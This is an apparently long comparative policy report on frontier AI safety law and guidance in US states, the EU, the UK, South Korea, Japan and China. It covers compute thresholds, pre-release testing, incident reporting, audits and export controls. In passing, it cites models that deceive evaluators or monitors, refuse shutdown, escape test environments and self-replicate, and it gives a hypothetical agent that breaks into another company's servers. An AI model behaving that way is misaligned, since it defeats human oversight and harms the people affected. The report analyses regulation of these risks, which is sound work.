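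Two Californian bills would go further on outside checking. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, but would not require developers to hire one. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, July 2026) still listed California as requiring no independent audit.

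A federal law could override state AI laws, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. Congress has so far resisted attempts to remove state AI laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on them from a budget bill. The White House then issued an executive order that seeks to limit such laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on the courts and on how much a state minds losing the money. Other federal proposals would add duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced model. A binding federal framework was still only a possibility when Latham & Watkins compared the state laws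 in July 2026.

In California and New York, a developer could meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state accepts as equivalent. Illinois would accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

### Europe, Britain, South Korea and Japan

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

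Those duties are binding but general. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter that explains how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

The United Kingdom has no law aimed at frontier developers. The government said in 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but it still relies on voluntary agreements. AISI is a capable outside evaluator, but it tests the models that developers choose to give it, and nothing compels them to do so. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which Britain co-hosted, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its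 risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it deals with matters such as labelling AI-generated content and the use of AI in sensitive fields like health care and hiring, but one article covers the most powerful systems. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. These duties are binding but not very detailed, and the maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

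Japan passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI research and use. The law created a headquarters under the prime minister to draw up a national AI plan, and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give advice or guidance. The law contains no penalties and no duties specific to frontier models, so developers in Japan still choose their own precautions, with guidelines to advise them.

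The table sets out the main differences. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

| | Who is covered | Before release | Incident reports | Outside audit | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, June 2026 | Volunteers, with models chosen for cyber capability | Up to 30 days' government access | None | None | None |
| California, 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Own framework; public report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | None | None |
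| New York, 2027 | As California | As California, plus registration | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | None | None once registered |
| Illinois, 2027–28 | As California | As New York | As New York | Yearly from 2028 | None once registered |
| EU, 2025 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; others by designation | Evaluation and risk reduction; the Code adds a report to the regulator | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
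| South Korea, 2026 | 10²⁶ operations plus further conditions | Risk assessment, with results to the ministry | No fixed deadline | None | The minister can order a company to end a violation |
| UK and Japan | No frontier duties | None | None | None | None specific to frontier models |

### Which developers are covered

Lawmakers want their rules to cover dangerous models before anyone knows exactly what those models can do. They use training compute as a stand-in because a developer can estimate it in advance. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens of training text. If Larch, the invented developer, trained a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens, it would use about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nine times the European threshold and just below the American one.

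The state laws also count operations used in later training. If Larch spends another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

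Compute is a crude measure of danger. A developer that is short of chips may stay below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still produce a model only a few months behind the frontier, for instance with a more efficient design. Chinese developers have a strong reason to work this way, so the threshold may miss some of their models even though the American laws apply to foreign companies. The lower European threshold is less likely to miss them, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. California would take longer to adjust. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

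The states require a safety framework only from a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois drafted their penalties in the same way. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and face no fine under these provisions for failing to report a disaster.

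The New York law does not cover companies that merely build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is sensible for a shop that adds a chatbot to its website, but it also means that someone who uses a little extra training to remove the refusals from a model with published weights will usually have no duties under these laws.

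### What a developer must test before release

The three state laws require a large developer to write and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, checks whether a model has reached them, applies safeguards and reviews those safeguards before deploying the model. None of the laws specifies a test that a model must pass, but breaking the framework is itself an offence. The main achievement of these laws is to make a voluntary promise binding.

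It also rewards vague promises. If Larch commits to 40 specific tests and skips one, it has broken the law. If its rival Alder commits only to "appropriate testing", a prosecutor will struggle to prove a violation. New York tries to limit this by requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. The difference could matter in court, but neither wording sets a minimum level of safety.

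The laws cover "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, the last of these leaves out attacks in which a human hacker directs the model throughout. That is a large gap, since governments test frontier models for cyber skills because they worry about hackers using them. The June executive order covers this risk but makes every precaution voluntary.

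The European Code is much more specific about procedure. A developer that signs it must first write a framework, finishing it within four weeks of telling the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The framework sets out when the developer will run tests during development, the levels of risk it will accept and the safeguards it will use at each level. It must also include an estimate of when the developer's models will reach the next level.

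The developer then identifies the risks, which must include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, it gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. Testers must have enough time and computing power, and they must try to bring out the model's full abilities, as a determined attacker would. Larch would therefore break the Code if it cut a model's token budget to make the model fail a hacking test, but California's law would allow this if Larch's framework did.

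Next the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. It may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then repeat the assessment. It sends the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report is due by release, though a developer acting in good faith can get up to 15 more working days.

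The company also has to give named people responsibility for managing risk, with enough money and staff to do so, and keep records. After release, it must continue to watch for new risks and update the report when the reasoning in it no longer holds.

The Code is clearly more rigorous than the state laws in coverage, and it leaves less room for a token effort. But it shares their central weakness, which is that the developer chooses how much risk is acceptable. Two companies with similar models could follow every step and reach opposite decisions. The AI Office can question a developer's reasoning, which is an advantage over a system in which the regulator mostly receives documents.

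### What the public learns, and how developers must secure weights

The American state laws do more to inform the public. A large developer must post its framework on its website and publish a report no later than the release of each new model. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can say so and still comply. Developers may black out trade secrets, or details whose release would endanger security, as long as they describe what they removed and why.

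Signatories to the European Code give more detail to the AI Office and less to the public. They publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outside researcher could therefore learn more about a model from a report published for California than from one written for Europe. The Californian approach is better for reassuring rival developers that a company is being careful, a goal supported by some of the race models, while the European approach is more useful to a regulator with enough staff.

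A developer can change its framework, but the state laws require it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The text seems to let Larch weaken a threshold, release a model the next day, and publish the change and its justification almost a month later. The report accompanying the release would make this harder to hide, because it has to summarise the steps taken under the framework.

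The state laws require the framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, but they set no minimum standard. A company that keeps its weights on a poorly guarded server may therefore comply if it describes its arrangements accurately. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the Code, the developer must state which attackers it aims to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, and adopt measures that achieve this. It must keep those measures in place until it publishes or deletes the weights.

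### What counts as an incident, and how fast to report it

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. All three require the developer to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. How strict these rules are depends more on the definition of an incident than on the length of the deadline.

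The three states use the same definition. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Catastrophic harm also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Suppose one of Larch's AI agents leaves its test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies customer records, causing $5 million in damage but no injuries. Larch apparently doesn't have to report this to the state unless the agent also deceived Larch in the way the law describes. Larch apparently also doesn't have to report it if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of its best model and keeps quiet about the theft. These are the near misses that regulators and other developers could learn most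 from.

The European Code defines reportable incidents more broadly and sets different deadlines for different types. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights or a model copying itself to an outside system. It has ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer would have to report the weights theft within five days, and probably the break-in too.

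Other developers may learn little from the reports, because the American states keep them confidential and plan to publish only anonymous yearly summaries. California's first summary is due in January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029. Confidentiality may encourage a company to report honestly, but a summary published a year later won't help a competitor fix the same fault in time.

Employees are another source of information. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. An engineer who discovers a problem but doesn't have those responsibilities would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. New York's RAISE Act has neither provision.

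### Who checks the developer's account

Illinois is the first American state to require an outside check on large developers, which must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) stress this requirement when comparing Illinois with the other two states in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

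Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, model reports and internal risk summaries. Latham & Watkins describe the audit as covering the whole act, but the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak one should get a clean report.

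The independence rules reasonably bar the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require the work to take place on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must then publish the report with redactions. The state's access to the report is also subject to redactions, so officials may never read the most sensitive findings.

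A shortage of auditors may be a bigger problem at first. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify, because traditional auditors lack AI safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The 18 months between signing and the first audits give the market some time to adjust.

The European Code involves outsiders earlier, to test models for systemic risk. Developers that sign it must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. These evaluators can discover that a model is dangerous, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the company did what it promised. A thorough system would have both. Illinois will require audits of large developers from 2028, without exceptions like those in the Code.

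### Whether anyone can forbid a release

No jurisdiction in the table requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before release. New York and Illinois come closest in form. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither act lets the regulator reject a developer because its model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, which over a full year is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

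In California, New York and Illinois, the state attorney general can seek a fine after a violation. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Someone who thinks a release would be reckless cannot use these laws to stop it. A developer that honestly reports a high risk has met its duty to disclose it, and can go ahead with the release unless its own framework forbids it.

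The European Commission has more power. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It decides case by case, and there is no general requirement for approval. A recall does little once people have downloaded a model's weights, so the most important rule for open-weight models is the Code's requirement to hold a model back until the developer judges the risk acceptable.

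There is a case for limiting any power to forbid releases. Tests of dangerous capabilities are unreliable, and officials may refuse too often because they can be blamed for a disaster but not for blocking a useful model. A veto in one state could also delay products across the country. These are better reasons for a narrow power with a high standard of proof than for no power at all, especially over the release of model weights.

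### Duties that start before release

The three state laws are stronger on internal use than their focus on transparency suggests. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the developer needs the regulator's agreement.

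Incident reports can also concern internal models. The rules on protecting model weights apply to unreleased models, and registration in New York and Illinois covers development as well as deployment. But the public report on a model's risks is due only when the developer makes the model available to others, which doesn't include giving the model to an outside evaluator for testing.

None of these laws requires a developer to stop a training run. The South Korean act covers the whole life of a system but gives little detail about training. The European Code comes closest to regulating training. Under it, a developer must run tests at set points during development and may continue only if it judges the risk acceptable.

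The AI Act also has a gap, because its duties depend on a model being placed on the European market. If Larch trains a powerful model in California, uses it for a year to write code and design its successor, and never offers it to anyone else, the act probably doesn't apply. Larch would still be covered by California's law, which would require it to secure the weights as its framework describes, manage the risks of internal use and send the state its summaries. The public would not see those summaries, and if Larch's framework set its thresholds too high, Larch could correctly report that the model had crossed none of them.

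## Legal duties and official guidance in China

In China, a regulator must approve a frontier model before the developer can offer it to the public as a service. The United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan do not require regulators to approve frontier models before release. The Chinese regulator mostly checks what the model says, and much less what it could help someone do. Chinese officials and experts do write about weapons and loss of control, but almost entirely in non-binding guidance.

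### From finished model to public launch

Suppose Alder, Larch's fictional rival, is a Chinese company about to launch a chatbot. Its main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet, data and AI. The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to register with the regulator and pass a safety assessment before release. In practice, this requirement applies to almost any public chatbot.

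Alder must complete two procedures. One is algorithm registration, which China introduced in 2022 for recommendation feeds and later extended to AI-generated content. Alder enters the algorithm's type and purpose in a national register and attaches a risk assessment.

The other procedure, called filing, is more demanding. Alder tests the model itself or hires a firm to do it, then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its instructions to the people who labelled the training data. Officials also test the model with their own questions, and the national CAC decides whether to approve the filing. Alder can't open the service to the public until the CAC approves it. A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model has to complete a simpler registration with the local office.

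The 2023 measures state broad goals. A model must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect people's rights and fair competition, and be adequately transparent and reliable. A technical standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical criteria for these goals. The standard is only "recommended", so Alder could in theory prove its model's safety another way, but a company that wants its filing accepted has little reason to try.

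Under the standard, Alder starts with its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Its staff must also check at least 4,000 pieces of data by hand and find at least 98% of them acceptable. Alder then builds three sets of questions:

- a main set of at least 2,000, from which it draws at least 1,000, with acceptable answers to 90% or more;
- a set of at least 500 that the model should refuse, with refusals for 95% or more;
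- a set of at least 500 that the model should answer, with refusals for 5% or less.

The third set includes harmless questions about Chinese history, culture and politics. Without it, Alder could pass by building a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

### What the questions are about

The main set must cover 31 categories of risk, with eight under core socialist values, nine under discrimination, five under commercial misconduct, seven under individual rights and two under reliability. Three of the eight under core socialist values are plainly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the country's image, and separatism. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The political share is therefore between 10% and 26% of the categories, depending on how widely "political" is defined.

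The minimum question counts lead to a similar result. Each category under core socialist values or discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and every other category needs at least 20. That makes at least 400 questions on core socialist values, or 20% of a 2,000-question set, and at least 450 on discrimination. The minimums add up to 1,130, so Alder can distribute the other 870 as it likes. Developers don't publish their question sets, and the real shares may be quite different.

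Most of the assessment's categories concern ordinary product safety, so it is a little unfair to describe it as political censorship alone. But none of them is specifically about helping someone build a weapon or break into a network. The closest two, the promotion of terrorism and harm to people's physical or mental health, together require only 70 questions, or 3.5% of the set, and those could all be about extremist slogans and bad medical advice. A model could therefore pass without anyone having checked whether it can help make a nerve agent.

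The test's format is also wrong for catastrophic risks. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but a model that gave usable instructions for a pathogen one time in ten would be very dangerous. A test of answers to single questions doesn't measure what a skilled attacker could get the model to do over several hours with the right tools.

### What the filing rules leave out

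The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Alder could therefore use a powerful model in-house for a year to write code or design its successor, without filing anything. California's law covers internal use, but only weakly. The Chinese exemption matters more as models become more useful for AI research, because a developer may then take its largest risks before launch.

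How the measures apply to open-weight models is less clear. They cover services, and on a plain reading Alder doesn't provide a service by uploading weights for others to run. The leading Chinese developers also run public chatbots, so they generally have to file anyway. But filing was designed for products that the provider can keep monitoring and correcting, which isn't possible with open weights.

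Several other rules are binding. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. Both sets of rules protect the public from harms including fraud and emotional dependence, but do little about catastrophic risk. The Cybersecurity Law, which China amended in October 2025, now includes general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

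The rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents are more relevant. According to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties* (2025), since November 2025 an ordinary network operator has had four hours to report an incident to the provincial regulator, or one hour if it affects critical infrastructure. The deadlines depend on the incident's severity. If hackers stole the weights of Alder's best model, Alder would probably have to tell the authorities the same day. Larch, in California, apparently wouldn't have to report the theft unless someone was hurt. But these are general rules for computer networks and wouldn't cover a user who got help with a pathogen from a model that was working normally.

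### What the guidance says about weapons and loss of control

The most important official guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by the national computer emergency centre and TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. The first version appeared in September 2024 and the second a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), by two Carnegie Endowment researchers, stresses that Framework 2.0 is not binding, but describes it as a significant change because it covers catastrophic risks in much more depth than the first version.

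Framework 2.0 warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive material on them out of training data. This would suit Chinese developers well, since it is one of the few precautions that still works after a developer publishes the weights. To address loss of control over AI systems, the framework calls for humans to keep the final say at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click shutdown for extreme situations. Those measures depend on someone controlling the computers that run the model, so they offer little protection once an open-weight model has spread.

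The authors also acknowledge that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. Sheehan and Singer find the response unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

TC260 released Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The biggest change is its treatment of AI agents. According to the Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (OhmyNews, 2026), an appendix proposes that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a human approve high-risk actions, and that operators revoke an agent's credentials when they retire it. The framework also discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down, and sorts risks into five levels.

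The same framework covers threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. It also classes foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk inherent in AI. Such a broad list gives little indication of which risks officials would address first, and other evidence suggests that loss of control isn't near the top. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, rated it a "medium-low" priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT considered the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Its report didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although it did include tests of whether coding models would help with cyberattacks.

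Official attention may have grown since then. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that promotes frontier safety in China, so it has some incentive to find progress, but its newsletters also record the gaps.

Companies have also made their own promises. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by attacking them and checking their alignment (whether they behave as intended). The July 2025 version, adopted at a session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association, adds a promise to assess the abuse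 of AI "in frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the phrase is vague enough that a company could read it differently. Five more companies signed. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but hasn't published the results.

The most specific Chinese document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in July 2025. It closely resembles the safety frameworks of American developers. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model crosses one biological red line if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework lists tests of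 biological knowledge and laboratory skill to check for this. Concordia AI and the laboratory offer the framework as a voluntary model for developers.

| | Binding? | Weapons and cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes, for public services | Not addressed directly | Not addressed |
| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but important for filing | No category of their own | No category |
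| Incident-reporting rules, 2025 | Yes | Cybersecurity incidents only | Only if it causes such an incident |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 | No | Keep dangerous knowledge out of training data | Human control and emergency shutdown; limits on agents in 3.0 |
| AI Safety Commitments, 2024 and 2025 | No | Assess abuse "in frontier fields" | General alignment checks |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | No | Red lines for cyber and biological risks | Red lines |

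### Plans to restrict the most capable models

China's open-weight strategy came under review in mid-2026. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), officials began closed-door talks in June about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The commerce ministry led the talks, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

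RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), summarising a Reuters report of 7 July, adds that both open and closed models were under discussion. Officials said they could also make it an offence to steal or leak model technology. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, attributes the talks to growing concern about what Chinese models can do in cyberattacks. It notes that the US government placed similar controls on Anthropic's latest models in June and later removed them.

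On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. They would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The proposal closest to a legal rule on loss of control would ban the export of AI that writes and adapts malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure. The abilities that count towards this ban include escaping from a test environment and self-replication, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

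For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights);
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or even safety.

The first condition matches California's threshold, and no released Chinese model was thought to meet it by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The second condition, based on parameter count, covers four models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Parameter count is a better fit for companies short of chips, because they often build very large models that use only a small part of the network for each task.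 It is also easy to avoid, because a developer could train a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and lose very little.

The draft is much milder towards open weights than the July talks suggested. Technology that is already public would be exempt. In a statement reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences, amounting to little more than notification, for restricted technology that a company wants to release openly. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through apps and online services without a licence. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He expects the ministries to use the licences more to monitor releases than to obstruct them, but notes that they could later use the same mechanism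 to delay or block a release.

This is an odd arrangement for a safety measure. Publishing weights is the one step that a developer can't reverse, yet most models would get an automatic licence for it, with no test of what the model can do. The exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the list takes effect, as ChinaTalk observes. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property, which fits the details better than the ministry's explanation that they keep AI safe and under human control.

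Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list. This duty also covers exports already under way. The proposed bans and licensing requirements were still a draft on 20 November, when Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled.

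### Whether the Chinese system is stricter

The argument that China is stricter rests on checks that no Western government has. A Chinese developer needs the regulator's approval before a public launch, officials test the model themselves by putting questions to it, and a company that hasn't filed can't legally offer the service. In California, by contrast, a developer can publish a frank account of a serious risk and release the model on the same day. China was also the first country to adopt binding rules on AI, according to a study cited by Zhang and colleagues.

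Critics reply that this strictness is aimed at other problems. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary reasons. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that the rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. CAICT, which has no obvious reason to criticise the system, observes that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws and values.

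Some Chinese experts think the rules are too weak to meet their own aims. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls them fragmented and poorly coordinated. He wants a comprehensive AI law, and he also wants the central government to have the power to suspend the development or use of AI systems that pose extreme risks. According to Concordia AI, he concedes that China's legal scholars disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed. The government could probably stop a company without such a law, but developers can't plan for this if the conditions for it aren't stated.

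An article in *Science*, whose co-authors include staff of DeepSeek and Alibaba, describes the system quite differently. It praises the system as friendly to innovation and openness and highlights exemptions for open-source AI. Both companies have an interest in saying so, since they would like the exemptions to continue. Still, their praise suggests that China's safety regime is not the world's toughest.

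The critics have the better argument on catastrophic risk. By the four tests of rigour, China's filing system is strong on binding force and outside checking, but it barely covers catastrophic risk. No binding Chinese rule requires a developer to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon or evade human control. The European rules require such tests, and California at least makes large developers follow their own plans for these risks.

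Chinese officials turn guidance into standards quickly, which could change this. Four months after releasing its first framework, TC260 published a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards were in effect within a year. Ten days after Framework 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to go from guidance to standards much faster than the United States. Officials could then add questions about pathogens and hacking to an existing approval process. But the first standards TC260 finished were about labelling, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China still gives more weight to development than to risk.

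### Safety frameworks as emergency planning

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to bring catastrophic risks into the binding system without waiting for an AI law. Since February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan has listed AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the emergencies to monitor and prevent. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, limiting harm, and rebuilding. TC260 applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines from September 2025, which sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels. The guidelines aren't binding, and they focus more on content and security incidents than on preventing a catastrophe.

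The proposal would use safety frameworks, which Zhang and colleagues call frontier safety policies, in the first two phases. In the first phase, Alder would write its framework, including its capability thresholds. In the second, it would run the framework's tests at set intervals and watch for suspicious use. If something went wrong, Alder would restrict access to the model, including for its own staff, and notify the authorities. Afterwards it would investigate without assigning blame and revise its framework. Regulators would require both the framework and the tests for catastrophic risk.

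The proposal's appeal is mostly practical. Officials have already used the four phases for epidemics and industrial accidents, and they can prepare for an AI catastrophe without accepting that one is likely. The proposal also covers development, where the filing rules don't apply.

Three Chinese companies signed the voluntary international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had published the safety framework it promised. Eight of the 20 signatories worldwide had not published one. Companies can also weaken the frameworks they do publish. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to require frameworks by law.

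A legal duty would still not settle who sets the thresholds. If Alder may choose its own, the Chinese rule will have the same weakness as the American state laws. Zhang and colleagues suggest standard tests of dangerous capabilities, which would help officials compare companies. But someone would also have to decide which result is bad enough to stop a release, and because China relies on open weights, that decision would have to come before the developer publishes the model.

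## Who can enforce the rules, and what they have done so far

To enforce a safety rule, a government needs people who can tell when a developer has broken it and the legal power to act. The European Union has strong powers over frontier developers but only a few dozen officials to supervise the most capable models. Britain has the best-funded testers but no power to compel anyone. In the most drastic intervention of 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic then withdrew both worldwide.

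| | Legal power over developers | Access to unreleased models | Staff and budget | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, order changes, and restrict or recall a model | Can demand access, but its reach over models still in testing is disputed | About 145 staff, some 35 of them on the most capable models | Up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
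| US testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | None | By voluntary agreement | $10m a year, or $15m with a loan | None |
| US Super Intelligence Force | None | None of its own | Temporary, with 120 days to report | None |
| Attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois | Can seek fines for breaches of state law | None; the states receive documents | Unclear | Up to $1m per violation; up to $3m for repeats in New York and Illinois |
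| UK AISI | None | By voluntary agreement | Over 100 technical staff; £66m a year | None |
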